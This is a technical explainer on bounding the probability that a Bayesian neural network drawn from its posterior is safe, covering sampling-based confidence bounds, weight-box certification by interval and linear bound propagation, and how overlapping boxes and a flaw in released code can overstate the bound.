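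With 350,000 sampled inputs and at least 99% confidence, their method certified perturbations up to 3.62 times as large as CROWN, an early sound method of this family. They tested ten images per network. The guarantee is weaker than a count of passes in two ways. First, the confidence level is approximate, because it relies on a theorem about the limit of many samples and on an exponent estimated from the data. Second, the ranges loosen as the required confidence rises. In a test against a stronger sound method, they were tighter up to a confidence 1 − p of 0.995 and looser above it. A network with 1,000 neurons needs p = 5 × 10^−6 for 99% confidence overall, which is far stricter, although their method also showed gains at 99% overall in a separate comparison.

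Other methods assess how likely a fixed network is to behave acceptably on random inputs. *BaB-prob* (2025) reached a confidence above 1 − 10^−4 on more than 99.5% of the problems it solved. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) avoids sampling error by finding regions of inputs that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and uses samples only to locate the boundary between them.

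None of these guarantees is about P_safe, but a statistical verifier can still be used to count safe draws. Suppose it wrongly passes an unsafe network with probability at most η, independently for each draw. A drawn network then fails the check with probability at least (1 − P_safe)(1 − η). If the count bounds the probability of failure by 0.0092, and η = 0.01, then 1 − P_safe is at most 0.0092 / 0.99, or 0.0093. The verifier's errors barely loosen the bound, provided that η is right. The attacks that Cardelli and colleagues used have no known η, so they don't allow this correction.

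### Is a confidence level good enough?

Developers of sound methods object that sampling is not enough for safety-critical use. Wicker and colleagues describe statistical bounds as holding only with probability 1 − δ, and their own as holding with probability 1. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, argue that a 99.9% guarantee for an autonomous vehicle is insufficient if millions are on the road.

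These objections are about different probabilities. The vehicle example concerns P_safe. If a million cars each draw their own network and P_safe is 0.999, about a thousand will get an unsafe one, whether a proof or a sample established the 0.999. The example is therefore an equally strong objection to a sound bound of 0.999. Consistent with this, Lechner and colleagues change the posterior so that it produces only weights from a set proved safe, instead of bounding the probability.

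Wicker and colleagues' objection concerns δ, the chance that an unlucky sample yields a false bound. The reply is that δ can be made tiny with relatively few extra draws, since it enters the formulas only through its logarithm. Lowering δ from one in a hundred to one in a billion takes 4.5 times as many draws, so 2,250 safe draws give the same 0.991 that 500 gave before. At one in a billion, a bug in the verifier is probably a greater danger than an unlucky sample, and sound methods depend on complicated software too. The reply seems right when the draws are independent and there is a single specification, fixed in advance.

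Sound bounds still have one practical advantage, because anyone can check them by repeating a deterministic calculation, while a reader of a statistical bound has to trust that nobody discarded inconvenient samples. Announcing the random seed before the test largely solves this problem.

Showing by sampling that P_safe is extremely close to 1 is much harder. Proving a lower bound of p takes roughly ln(1/δ) / (1 − p) clean draws. At 99% confidence, a bound of 0.999 takes 4,603 draws, and a bound of 0.999999 takes about 4.6 million. People who verify chip designs by random simulation have the same problem, and *Probabilistic Verification for Modular Network-on-Chip Systems* (2025) reports that accurate results for rare events can take up to hundreds of thousands of runs. A proof about a whole region can do far better when it succeeds. For a network with two normally distributed weights, proving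 that every weight vector within six standard deviations of the mean in each coordinate is safe shows that P_safe is at least 1 − 4 × 10^−9. Matching that by sampling would take over a billion clean draws.

### Systems that run for ever

Lechner and colleagues also object that samples can simulate a system only for a finite time. Their concern is a network that steers a vehicle or robot, where each action changes the next input. Simulating 10,000 steps does not establish what happens at step 10,001. They mention a follow-up to Cardelli and colleagues' work that handled such control loops, but only over a finite horizon.

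The objection applies to simulation, but one can sample networks without simulating them. The checks behind P_safe are proofs about every input in T and involve no time limit. For a control system, one could draw a network, keep it fixed, and try to prove that the system never leaves a set of safe states. The pass or fail result would then apply to unlimited time, and the formulas above would still hold unchanged. Lechner and colleagues use proofs of this kind, though for whole sets of weights at once.

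Their systems, however, draw new weights at every step, which makes the objection a strong one. If each step independently had a 0.1% chance of drawing a network that causes an accident, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps would be 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, and it would approach zero as the system kept running. A lower bound on P_safe below 1, whether sound or statistical, therefore provides little information about such a system's long-run safety.

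### How the stated confidence can fail

The formulas assume one claim, a sample size fixed in advance, and independent draws. Practice often departs from all three.

An engineer may want bounds for 1,000 ranges of encounters between aircraft, using the same 500 networks for each. The chance that at least one of several claims is false is at most the sum of their individual chances. This rule, the union bound, doesn't require independence, so the engineer can reuse the networks. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) uses it to cover all the classes of an image classifier at once. To keep the total chance of error at 0.01, the engineer sets δ = 0.01/1,000 for each claim. Any range in which all 500 networks are safe then gets a bound of 0.977, compared with 0.991 if it were the only range. For a million ranges, the bound would be 0.964. Each of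 these bounds applies to one range separately. To bound the probability that one drawn network is safe in every range, the engineer counts a network as safe only if it passes all 1,000 checks, which makes a single claim that needs no correction.

Repeated testing can make a statistical bound unreliable if the developer stops only when the result looks good. Suppose P_safe is 0.99, and a developer tests a batch of 500 networks, throws it away if any network fails, and starts again. A batch has no failures with probability 0.0066, but over 100 batches the chance of at least one such batch is 48%, and the developer would then report a false lower bound of 0.991 on P_safe. Recomputing an ordinary confidence interval after every draw and stopping when it looks good enough causes a milder version of the same problem. *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?* (Denoodt and Hess, 2026)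 instead uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that all contain the true value at once with probability 1 − δ, so the user can look at any time and stop for any reason.

Denoodt and Hess apply confidence sequences to the averaged prediction of a Bayesian network. On 1,000 images from a 100-class dataset, their rule used 48.6 draws per image on average and chose the same class as a 1,000-draw reference for 99.8% of the images. A fixed sample size needed 136 draws to do as well. Confidence sequences work for any quantity between 0 and 1, including a safety check scored as 0 or 1. The scheme of Cardelli and colleagues recomputes an interval after every draw, so stopping early requires an argument that the 92.5% confidence still holds after repeated checks. Drawing all 292 networks every time removes the need for that argument.

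If a team tests 20 posteriors on 500 draws each and ships the best, part of the winner's score is luck. To correct for this, the team can divide δ by 20, which lowers the bound to 0.985 when all 500 draws are safe, or test the winner on fresh draws. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), on image fingerprinting, uses one sample to select the class to certify and an independent sample to certify it.

The perturbation size is one thing that can be chosen after sampling without weakening the bound. If we draw 500 networks from the posterior, we can find, for each one, the largest perturbation of an image against which the verifier can prove it safe, and take the smallest of the 500 sizes. With 99% confidence, P_safe for that size is at least 0.991. This could be false only if all 500 networks came from the most robust part of the posterior, a part with mass below 0.991, and the chance of that is at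 most 1%.

A computer can easily draw independent weight vectors from a normal posterior, but Hamiltonian Monte Carlo produces a chain in which each vector depends on the previous one. Cardelli and colleagues fed such chains into the same stopping rule. The Clopper–Pearson bound does not cover this case, because, as *CORE-RL* states, it requires independent trials with the same probability. In an extreme example, if a chain repeated each vector ten times before moving on, 500 safe draws would contain only 50 independent ones, and the bound at 99% confidence would be 0.912. Keeping only every tenth vector would fix that example, but it would not help if the chain had never reached an unsafe region that holds, say, a fifth of the posterior's mass. Every draw would then be safe, however many the user kept.

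## How does a box of weights around a sample give a bound above zero?

A sound bound above zero relies on the network's continuity. If a weight vector is safe by some margin, all vectors close enough to it are also safe, and this neighbourhood has positive mass under a normal posterior.

### Safe networks have safe neighbours

Suppose linear inequalities define S, for example "the correct class scores at least as high as class 7". The network's slack at an input is the amount by which the tightest inequality holds there. In the two-weight example, the slack is 1 minus the output, so the vector (1, 0.5) has slack 0.5. A weight vector is safe if its slack is at least zero at every input in T, and safe with room to spare if its slack is positive at every input in T.

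A network computes its output by additions, multiplications and ReLUs, so the output changes continuously with the weights and the input together. If a weight vector w is safe with positive slack at every input in T, then for each x in T there is a distance r_x > 0 such that the slack stays positive while the weights are within r_x of w and the input is within r_x of x. T usually contains infinitely many inputs, so the r_x could get arbitrarily close to zero as x varies. If T is compact, which for a set of input vectors means closed and bounded, like a box of pixel values, then finitely many of the input neighbourhoods cover T. The smallest of their distances, r, is positive, and every weight vector within r of w is safe on all of T.

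The argument fails for an unbounded T. One counterexample is the network f^w(x) = w·x, where outputs between −1 and 1 are acceptable and T contains every real number. The weight w = 0 always gives output 0, well inside the acceptable range. But w = 0.001 gives an output of 2 at x = 2,000, and every other non-zero weight also fails at some large enough input.

The neighbourhood of radius r contains a weight box centred on w. A normal density is positive everywhere, so it has a positive minimum on that box, and the mass of the box is at least this minimum times its volume. By contrast, a posterior that confines each weight to a bounded range gives zero mass to any box outside that range, even if every network in the box is safe.

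How large is r? Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, give a formula for a classifier at a single input. They study how far weights must move to change a prediction, partly to find out when compressing a network could activate a hidden backdoor. Let γ be the margin, meaning the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, and let L be a number such that moving the weights by a distance d changes the scores by at most L·d. Then no weight change shorter than

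γ / (√2 · L)

can change the predicted class. To cover all of T, one needs the smallest margin over T and an L that holds for every input in T.

In a network with several layers, L also depends on the weights themselves, because weights multiply one another. In the two-weight example, the output near (1, 0.5) is w1·w2, and within a distance r of that vector it changes by at most r·(1.118 + r), where 1.118 is the vector's length. This change stays below the slack of 0.5 up to r = 0.34, which is most of the true radius, since the nearest unsafe vectors are 0.39 away. For large networks, Evans and Tanner estimate L, so an error in the estimate can make the computed radius wrong.

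*Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) limits how much the difference between two class scores can change when every weight in one layer moves by at most ε. For the last layer, the limit is 2ε times the sum of the activations entering it. If those activations sum to 50 and ε is 0.001, the difference changes by at most 0.1. For an earlier layer, the limit is also multiplied by a factor for each later layer, roughly the largest total of absolute weights into any one unit. If these totals are around 10, each additional layer makes the guaranteed box about ten times narrower. Continuity guarantees a box of positive width, but the width provable this way may be tiny.

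### The edge of the safe set

The continuity argument does not cover weight vectors with zero slack. In the two-weight example, the vector (1, 1) gives an output of exactly 1, which is safe, but (1.01, 1.01) is unsafe. No box centred on (1, 1) is safe, however narrow. The vector still lies in a safe box, because it is the top corner of the square [0, 1]².

A weight vector can have zero slack even when all the vectors near it are safe. If the specification required an output of at most 0, the vector (−1, 1) would have zero slack. But the inner ReLU is inactive for every vector close to it, so their outputs are also 0 and they are all safe.

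The edge of H in the example is the curve w1·w2 = 1, which has no area, so leaving it out doesn't change the probability. The edge also has zero probability for ReLU networks in general when T is a box and S has flat faces. A theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski lets us remove the phrase "for every x in T" and describe H by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities in the weights. The edge of any set with such a description has zero volume, and so zero mass under a normal posterior. So a safe network drawn from the posterior has a safe neighbourhood with probability 1, and whenever P_safe is positive there is a safe box with positive mass.

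Every point of H can lie on its edge. For example, if only an output of exactly 0.5 were acceptable, H would be the curve w1·w2 = 0.5. No box would fit inside it, so the bound would be zero, which would be exact because P_safe would also be zero.

### Sample, widen, check and add

Since no one knows the shape of H for a real network, one has to search for safe boxes. The 2020 method of Wicker and colleagues, outlined earlier, does this in five steps:

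1. Draw a weight vector from the posterior.
2. Widen it into a box by letting each weight move up to λ standard deviations either way.
3. Compute limits that contain every output the network can give, for any weights in the box and any input in T.
4. Keep the box if everything within those limits is acceptable, and otherwise discard it.
5. After a chosen number of draws, add up the masses of the boxes kept.

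The last step is correct as written only if the boxes don't overlap. In the second step, the 2020 pseudocode multiplies the margin by each weight's variance, while the released code, which Batten and colleagues reprint, multiplies it by the standard deviation. For a weight with standard deviation 0.001, the pseudocode's box would be a thousand times narrower. The half-width λ here is measured in standard deviations.

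Unlike in a statistical bound, the random draws here only supply candidate centres for the boxes. The third and fourth steps prove the bound, so the draws need not be independent, and the user may discard inconvenient ones, stop at any time, or take the centres from an optimiser instead. Wicker and colleagues note that the output is a valid lower bound whatever heuristic produces the boxes. Drawing from the posterior is a sensible heuristic because it tends to place boxes where the posterior density is high.

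When the weights are independent, the mass of a box is the product given earlier, with one factor for each weight. Every factor is positive if the box has some width in every direction, but the product of many factors below 1 can be very small.

If the posterior includes correlations between weights, the probability of a box is no longer the product of the probabilities of each weight's interval. Wicker and colleagues (2023) refer to standard numerical methods for integrating the posterior over the box. Li and colleagues, who study a fixed network with normally distributed inputs, rotate the box to line up with the correlations, which makes the product formula valid again. A rotated box of weights would no longer give each weight its own interval, and the usual checks rely on those intervals.

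Choosing λ involves a trade-off, which the two-weight example shows. Suppose we take the four draws in the table and try two half-widths.

| Drawn weights | Output | Mass kept, λ = 0.25 | Mass kept, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.8, 0.3) | 0 | 0.027 | 0.105 |
| (0.2, −0.4) | 0 | 0.035 | 0.134 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.021 | discarded |
| (1.6, 1.2) | 1.92 | discarded | discarded |
| Total | | 0.084 | 0.239 |

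At λ = 0.5, the box around (1, 0.5) contains the corner (1.5, 1), whose output is 1.5, so we discard the box although its centre is safe. We keep one box fewer than at λ = 0.25 but still get almost three times the mass. As λ grows, every box eventually fails, and a user has to find a good λ by trial.

### How far boxes get in the two-weight example

With only two weights, we can also place the boxes by hand. No output exceeds 1 in the square [−1, 1]², so the whole square is safe. Each weight lies within one standard deviation of its mean with probability 0.683, so the square's posterior mass is 0.683² = 0.466. This single box, centred on the mean, therefore gives a lower bound of 0.466 on P_safe.

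Several boxes that don't overlap do better, and they may be unbounded:

| Safe region | Mass |
|---|---|
| w1 ≤ 0, any w2 | 0.5 |
| w1 > 0, w2 ≤ 0 | 0.25 |
| w1 and w2 both in (0, 1] | 0.117 |
| w1 in (1, 2], w2 in (0, 0.5] | 0.026 |
| w1 in (0, 0.5], w2 in (1, 2] | 0.026 |
| Total | 0.919 |

The true value is 0.948. The missing 0.029 lies between the boxes and the curve w1·w2 = 1, and narrower boxes recover more of it. We can cut the range of w1 from 0 to 4 into strips of equal width and, in each strip, let w2 run from 0 up to 1 divided by the strip's largest w1. Together with the first two regions of the table, 8 strips of width 0.5 give 0.927, 40 strips of width 0.1 give 0.944, and 400 strips of width 0.01 give 0.947.

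Boxes give upper bounds too. A whole box is unsafe if there is one input at which every weight vector in the box gives an unacceptable output. In the example, every vector with both weights above 1 has a product above 1. That quadrant has mass 0.025, so P_safe is at most 0.975. In 2023, Wicker and colleagues suggested that adversarial attacks can help tighten the upper bound for real networks, since an attack searches for such an input.

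### Checking a whole box with intervals

Keeping a box requires a proof that covers infinitely many networks, each on infinitely many inputs. Bound propagation provides this proof by computing each layer's limits from those of the layer before. Its simplest form, interval propagation, stores one lower and one upper limit for every number in the network.

In the two-weight example, let the input x lie in [0.9, 1.1], w1 in [0.4, 0.6] and w2 in [0.8, 1.0]. Then w1·x lies between 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and 0.6 × 1.1 = 0.66. These values are all positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged. The output therefore lies between 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.288 and 1.0 × 0.66 = 0.66. This holds for every network in the box and every input in the range, so the box is safe.

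When a range includes negative numbers, multiplying the two lower ends may not give the smallest product. The smallest and largest products still occur where both quantities are at an end of their range, because the product is linear in each quantity when the other is fixed. For a weight in [−0.2, 0.3] and an activation in [1, 2], the four products of endpoints are −0.2, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, so the limits are −0.4 and 0.6. A unit's lower limit is the sum of the lower limits of its products and its bias, and its upper limit is the sum of their upper limits. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so it can be applied to the two limits directly. For an activation function that both rises and falls, Wicker and colleagues split the range into pieces on which it only rises or only falls.

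The limits in the first calculation are exact because x, w1 and w2 each enter it only once. Interval propagation becomes loose when the same quantity reaches the output by several routes. Suppose two hidden units h1 and h2 both equal x, with x in [0.9, 1.1], and the output is h1 − h2. The output is always 0. But interval propagation uses only the range of each unit, [0.9, 1.1], so its limits for the difference are 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 and 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2. Each limit pairs the lowest value of one unit with the highest value of the other, which no input produces.

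This problem arises in a classifier's last layer, where all class scores depend on the same hidden units. Suppose a hidden activation z lies in [1, 2], and its weight lies in [0.9, 1.0] for the correct class and [0.6, 0.7] for another. The two scores then lie in [0.9, 2] and [0.6, 1.4]. These ranges overlap, so comparing them does not prove that the correct class scores higher. Wicker and colleagues avoid this by building the comparison into the last layer, subtracting the weights before multiplying by z. The weight difference lies in [0.2, 0.4], so the score difference lies in [0.2, 0.8] and the correct class always scores higher.

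The bound stays valid even when the output limits are loose. The limits always contain the true outputs, so any box that passes is safe. A box that fails may be safe or unsafe, and discarding it can only lower the bound.

### Checking a whole box with lines

Linear propagation tracks how each unit's value depends on earlier quantities by storing two linear functions per unit instead of two numbers. One function never exceeds the unit's value, and the other never falls below it. In the example with h1 and h2, both functions for each unit are x itself, so the output h1 − h2 becomes x − x, and its lower and upper limits are both 0.

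A ReLU isn't linear over a range that includes both negative and positive arguments, so it needs a linear upper bound and a linear lower bound. If the argument z ranges over [−1, 1], the line 0.5z + 0.5 lies on or above the ReLU, and the constant 0 lies on or below it. If z stays on one side of zero, the ReLU is linear over the range, so no approximation is needed.

In a fixed network the activations are the only source of non-linearity. In a weight box every weight varies as well, and the product of a weight W and an activation z is linear in neither line's sense. Wicker and colleagues handle it with inequalities published by Garth McCormick in 1976. Let W range over [W_L, W_U] and z over [z_L, z_U]. Since W − W_L and z − z_L are never negative, neither is their product. Multiplying out gives

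W·z ≥ W_L·z + z_L·W − W_L·z_L.

The right-hand side is linear in W and z, because W_L and z_L are fixed numbers. Starting from (W_U − W)(z − z_L) ≥ 0 in the same way gives the upper limit

W·z ≤ W_U·z + z_L·W − W_U·z_L.

The error of either line is at most the width of the weight's range times the width of the activation's range. For W in [0.8, 1.0] and z in [0.36, 0.66], that is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

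We can see the gain by widening the weights in the example with h1 and h2. Let h1 = w1·x and h2 = w2·x, with both weights in [0.95, 1.05] and x in [0.9, 1.1] as before. Interval propagation puts each unit in [0.855, 1.155] and the difference in [−0.3, 0.3]. For the linear version, take the lower line for h1 and the upper line for h2:

h1 ≥ 0.95x + 0.9w1 − 0.855
h2 ≤ 1.05x + 0.9w2 − 0.945.

Subtracting gives h1 − h2 ≥ −0.1x + 0.9(w1 − w2) + 0.09. The right-hand side is smallest at x = 1.1, w1 = 0.95 and w2 = 1.05, where it equals −0.11. By symmetry, the upper limit is 0.11. The true output, (w1 − w2)·x, reaches both −0.11 and 0.11. The linear limits are therefore exact here, and nearly three times tighter than the interval limits.

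In a deeper network, the activation z in McCormick's lines has linear upper and lower bounds in terms of the input and the earlier weights. We replace z with its lower bound where its coefficient is positive and its upper bound where the coefficient is negative. Repeating this through every layer leaves a single linear function of the input and all the weights. This function is easy to minimize over the box: we set each variable to the lower end of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the upper end if it is negative.

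Linear propagation usually gives tighter limits than intervals, but not always. If W and z both range over [−1, 1], the lower line is −z − W − 1, which reaches −3 at W = z = 1, while interval propagation gives the product's true minimum of −1. A program can compute both kinds of limits and keep the tighter one. For a single product after a ReLU layer, z is never negative, so the minimum of the lower line equals the true minimum.

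The tighter limits from lines take longer to compute. For a network with K hidden layers whose largest weight matrix has n rows and m columns, Wicker and colleagues give a computing time proportional to K·n·m for intervals and K²·n·m for lines. On a collision-avoidance network with 512 hidden units, their program checked 10,500 boxes in 136 seconds with intervals and 723 seconds with lines, so a user with a fixed amount of time can try about five times as many boxes with intervals. Whether that helps more than the wider boxes that lines can accept depends on the network, and the advantage of many boxes over wide ones shrinks as the number of weights grows.

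### Exact checks need a different encoding

One exact way to check a ReLU network with fixed weights is mixed-integer linear programming, which is optimisation with linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. A standard encoding gives each ReLU a variable that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is inactive. The remaining constraints are linear because each layer multiplies its variable inputs by known weights.

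In a weight box the weights are variables too, and their products are the obstacle mentioned earlier. The product of a 0-or-1 variable and a bounded continuous one has an exact linear encoding, but the product of two continuous variables does not. In the two-weight example, checking whether a box contains an unsafe vector means checking whether w1·w2 can exceed 1 inside it, and no finite set of linear constraints expresses that condition exactly.

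For fully connected ReLU networks and weight boxes, one can avoid the obstacle exactly by replacing each product W·z with a single variable. The output z of a ReLU layer is never negative, so as W runs over its range, W·z takes every value from W_L·z to W_U·z. The new variable can therefore be any number between those two limits, which are linear in z, and W drops out of the problem. The replacement is exact because each weight is used in only one product when the network processes an input, so the values chosen for different products can't conflict. Inputs that may be negative need an extra 0-or-1 variable for their sign. Convolutional layers use the same weight in many places, so for them the replacement is sound but not exact.

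The ReLUs still need 0-or-1 variables, so the worst case is still exponential, and one has to solve a problem of this size for every box. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues used mixed-integer programming on sets of weights in their work on control systems, but Batten and colleagues describe that approach as feasible only for small networks. Most published bounds on P_safe therefore rely on intervals and lines, which take less computation.

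### When do the bounds approach P_safe?

The interior of H, meaning H without its edge, is a union of countably many boxes that overlap at most on their faces. We can build it by laying a grid over weight space, keeping the cells that fit inside, and repeatedly dividing the rest into finer cells. By countable additivity, the masses of these boxes add up to the mass of the interior, which equals P_safe for ReLU networks because the edge has mass zero. So if we could check any box exactly, finitely many boxes could give a bound as close to P_safe as we like, as the strips did in the two-weight example.

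Even with exact checks, sample-and-widen with a fixed λ may not approach P_safe. Suppose the output in the two-weight example had to lie between 0.9 and 1. The safe set would be the narrow band between the curves w1·w2 = 0.9 and w1·w2 = 1, with a mass of about 0.007. No square with sides longer than 0.051 fits inside this band. With λ = 0.1, every box would have sides of 0.2, so the procedure would return zero after any number of draws. To approach P_safe in general, the procedure has to shrink λ as the number of draws grows or divide boxes that fail.

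Li and colleagues take the second approach, using boxes of inputs. Their program starts with one large box that contains more than 99.999% of the probability. It repeatedly divides the undecided piece with the greatest probability and tries to prove each part safe or unsafe by linear propagation. It chooses the cuts by fitting a regression tree, a model that splits space into boxes, to its samples near the safety boundary. Li and colleagues argue that the total probability of the undecided pieces, which is the gap between the lower and upper bounds, falls below any chosen threshold after finitely many steps.

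If the specification's T is a single input, the same loop would work on weights, with the posterior in place of the input distribution. Only the weights vary, so shrinking a weight box brings the propagated limits closer to the network's true output. The obstacle is that the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of weights.

A further difficulty arises if T contains a range of inputs, because dividing the weights into smaller boxes does not narrow T. Consider again the network with output h1 − h2, where h1 = w1·x and h2 = w2·x, with x in [0.9, 1.1], and let outputs between −0.1 and 0.1 be acceptable. The weight vector (1, 1) always gives 0, which is well within the acceptable range. But even for a box of zero width around (1, 1), interval propagation gives limits of −0.2 and 0.2, so the check fails. For positive weights, the upper limit is 1.1w1 − 0.9w2 and the lower limit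 is 0.9w1 − 1.1w2. Both can be acceptable only if w1 + w2 ≤ 1. The check therefore fails for every box that contains a vector of positive weights with a larger sum, however narrow the boxes are and however many are used.

Wicker and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their bounds need not converge to P_safe as the number of samples grows, because bound propagation introduces errors of its own. As a box shrinks to a single weight vector, the limits computed for it approach those that the same propagation computes for that one fixed network. The lower bound can therefore approach at most the posterior mass of the networks that the propagation can prove safe one at a time.

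Sampling can estimate this ceiling. Batten and colleagues drew 50 networks from each of their posteriors and checked each one with interval propagation. For most of the posteriors, the share that passed was higher than the bounds from their boxes. Interval propagation had proved the networks that passed safe individually, so its looseness on T can't explain the gap. The gap must come from widening the samples into boxes and from the limited number of boxes.

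We can raise the ceiling by dividing T as well as the weights. If we cut the range [0.9, 1.1] into four pieces of width 0.05, interval propagation at (1, 1) returns limits of −0.05 and 0.05 on each piece, so a weight box of positive width can also pass. A box is safe if it passes on all four pieces. This works for one or two inputs, but halving the range of each of the 2,352 numbers in a small colour image would produce 2^2352 pieces.

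A tighter check is more practical. For the network with output h1 − h2, linear propagation finds the exact output limits at (1, 1). It also proves that the box with both weights within 0.04 of 1 is safe, with output limits of −0.088 and 0.088. Its precision is limited in larger networks, because the lines that bound a ReLU leave a gap whenever inputs in T can switch the unit on and off, and narrowing the weight box does not close that gap.

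## How are the probabilities of many boxes added correctly?

P_safe is at least the mass of the union of the safe weight boxes, the set of weight vectors that lie in at least one box. Adding the masses of the boxes gives this number only if the boxes don't overlap. Otherwise the sum counts the shared weight vectors more than once and can exceed P_safe. Wicker and colleagues therefore state their formula for the sum only for boxes with no points in common. The masses of boxes that only touch can also be added, because a shared face has mass zero.

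### Subtracting what the sum counts twice

In the two-weight example, the safe square [−1, 1]² has mass 0.466. The rectangle with w1 in [−2, 0.5] and w2 in [−2, 2] is also safe, because when both weights are positive, their product is at most 0.5 × 2 = 1. Its mass is 0.638. The two masses add up to 1.104, which can't be a probability.

The overlap of two boxes is easy to measure because it is also a box. For each weight, it runs from the larger of the two lower ends to the smaller of the two upper ends. Here, the overlap spans [−1, 0.5] for w1 and [−1, 1] for w2, and its mass is 0.364. Subtracting this once from the sum of the two boxes' masses gives the mass of their union, 0.741, which is a sound lower bound on P_safe.

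With three boxes, one adds the three masses, subtracts the three pairwise overlaps, and adds back the part that all three share, because the subtraction removed it entirely. Continuing the pattern gives the inclusion–exclusion rule, which Batten and colleagues name as the correct way to handle overlapping boxes. The rule is exact, but for m boxes it can have 2^m − 1 terms, which is about a million for 20 boxes.

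One can stop after the pairs and still have a valid lower bound, named after the statistician Carlo Emilio Bonferroni:

mass of the union ≥ (sum of the masses) − (sum of the pairwise overlaps).

If a weight vector lies in k boxes, the first sum counts it k times and the second subtracts it k(k − 1)/2 times, once for each pair of those boxes. The net count is 1 for k = 1 and k = 2, 0 for k = 3, and −2 for k = 4. It is never more than 1, so the result can't exceed the mass of the union. For 10,500 boxes, the largest number in the 2020 experiments on collision avoidance, there are about 55 million pairs, which a computer can handle.

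The Bonferroni bound gets worse when many boxes cover the same vectors. Suppose we add a third safe box to the example, with w1 in [−2, 2] and w2 in [−2, 0.5]. The union now has mass 0.852, but the Bonferroni bound falls from 0.741 to 0.568, because all three boxes share a region of mass 0.284 that the formula counts zero times.

We can avoid this by adding the boxes one at a time and crediting each with its own mass minus its overlaps with the boxes already added, or with zero if that difference is negative. If we start with the two rectangles, they contribute 0.638 and 0.191. The square's difference is negative, so it contributes zero and the bound is 0.829. The bound is sound because each box adds at least its credited mass to the union, and it is never lower than the Bonferroni bound.

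We can also cut the overlap away. To remove the square from the first rectangle, we slice off the part with w1 below −1, then the parts of the remainder with w2 below −1 and above 1. These three pieces don't overlap the square or one another, and adding their masses to the square's gives 0.741 again. Removing one box from another leaves at most two pieces per weight, but with many boxes we have to cut the pieces repeatedly, and their number can grow very quickly.

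If a statistical bound is enough, we can draw weight vectors from the posterior and count how many land in at least one box. Each test only compares numbers, which is much faster than verifying a network, so a million draws are practical. Sampling gives the bound some chance of being wrong, even though the proof for each box has none.

If we add the masses of overlapping unsafe boxes, we overstate the unsafe mass, and the upper bound on P_safe comes out too low. Using the Bonferroni lower bound on the unsafe mass fixes this.

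### How often do sampled boxes overlap?

Suppose we draw two weight vectors independently from a diagonal normal posterior and put a box around each with a half-width of λ standard deviations in every weight. The boxes overlap if, for every weight, the two drawn values differ by less than 2λ standard deviations. The difference between two draws of a weight is normal with standard deviation √2 times that of a single draw, so the boxes overlap in one weight with probability erf(λ) and in all n weights with probability erf(λ)^n.

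With λ = 1, two boxes around random draws overlap with probability 0.71 if there are two weights, 0.18 if there are ten, and less than one in ten million if there are 100. Narrow boxes in a large network are therefore almost always disjoint, and adding their masses is correct. But with λ = 2.5, two boxes overlap with probability 0.67 even if there are 1,000 weights. With many weights, only wide boxes can have much mass, so overlap is a problem mainly when the bound could be useful.

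### Can one merge overlapping boxes instead?

A single line of pseudocode in Wicker and colleagues' 2020 paper merges overlapping rectangles so that the list contains only disjoint ones. They write that the merging proceeds "iteratively over each dimension", meaning one weight at a time. This description fits more than one procedure, and not all of them are sound.

"Merge" most naturally means replacing two overlapping boxes with the smallest box that contains both. In the two-weight example, suppose one box has w1 in [−3, 0.3] and w2 in [−3, 3], and a second has these ranges swapped. Both are safe, because two positive weights from either box have a product of at most 0.9. The smallest box containing both is [−3, 3]², which has mass 0.995, more than the P_safe of 0.948. It contains unsafe vectors such as (2, 2), whose output is 4, so merging this way can give a false bound. Merging would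 be sound if the program also ran bound propagation on the merged box and kept it only if it passed.

Merging two boxes is exact if they have the same interval for every weight except one, but boxes centred on draws from a continuous posterior meet this condition with probability zero. Cutting the boxes into disjoint pieces, as above, also proceeds weight by weight and is sound, though it isn't usually called merging.

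Wicker and colleagues present the soundness of the whole algorithm as a direct consequence of their results on bound propagation and on sums over disjoint boxes, but neither result covers the merging step. The theorem holds if the merged boxes contain only weight vectors from boxes that passed the check, and can fail otherwise.

### The error in the released code

Batten and colleagues examined the program that accompanied the 2020 paper because they needed its method as a baseline for their own. For each weight, the program collects that weight's intervals from all the safe boxes, merges the intervals that overlap, and computes the probability that the weight falls in one of the resulting intervals. It then multiplies these probabilities across all the weights. The correct calculation instead multiplies the weights' probabilities within each box and then adds the products across boxes.

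With two disjoint boxes and two weights, let the first box's intervals have probabilities a1 and b1, and the second box's have a2 and b2. The correct total is a1·b1 + a2·b2. If the intervals don't overlap either, the program computes

(a1 + a2)(b1 + b2) = a1·b1 + a2·b2 + a1·b2 + a2·b1.

The last two terms are the masses of unchecked boxes that take one weight's interval from the first box and the other weight's from the second. In general, m boxes and n weights can give m^n combinations, of which only m passed a check.

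The relative error grows quickly with the number of weights. Consider the boxes [0, 1]^n and [−1, 0]^n under a standard normal posterior. They touch only at the origin, so adding their masses is correct. But the program merges the two intervals for each weight into [−1, 1], so it returns the mass of [−1, 1]^n. With two weights it returns 0.466 instead of 0.233, and with ten weights it returns 0.022 instead of 0.00004. Each further weight doubles the ratio of the returned mass to the correct total.

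The program's figure is never below the combined probability of the boxes that passed, because the set it measures contains all of them. The figure can still happen to be a valid lower bound on P_safe. In the two-weight example, all of [−1, 1]² is safe, so 0.466 is a valid bound, even though the program checked only two of the square's four quarters, which doesn't prove the whole square safe. With half-width 1.5, the boxes around (−1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) are both safe and have a total probability of 0.497. The program would merge both weights' intervals into [−3, 3] and return 0.995, which is above the true P_safe of 0.948.

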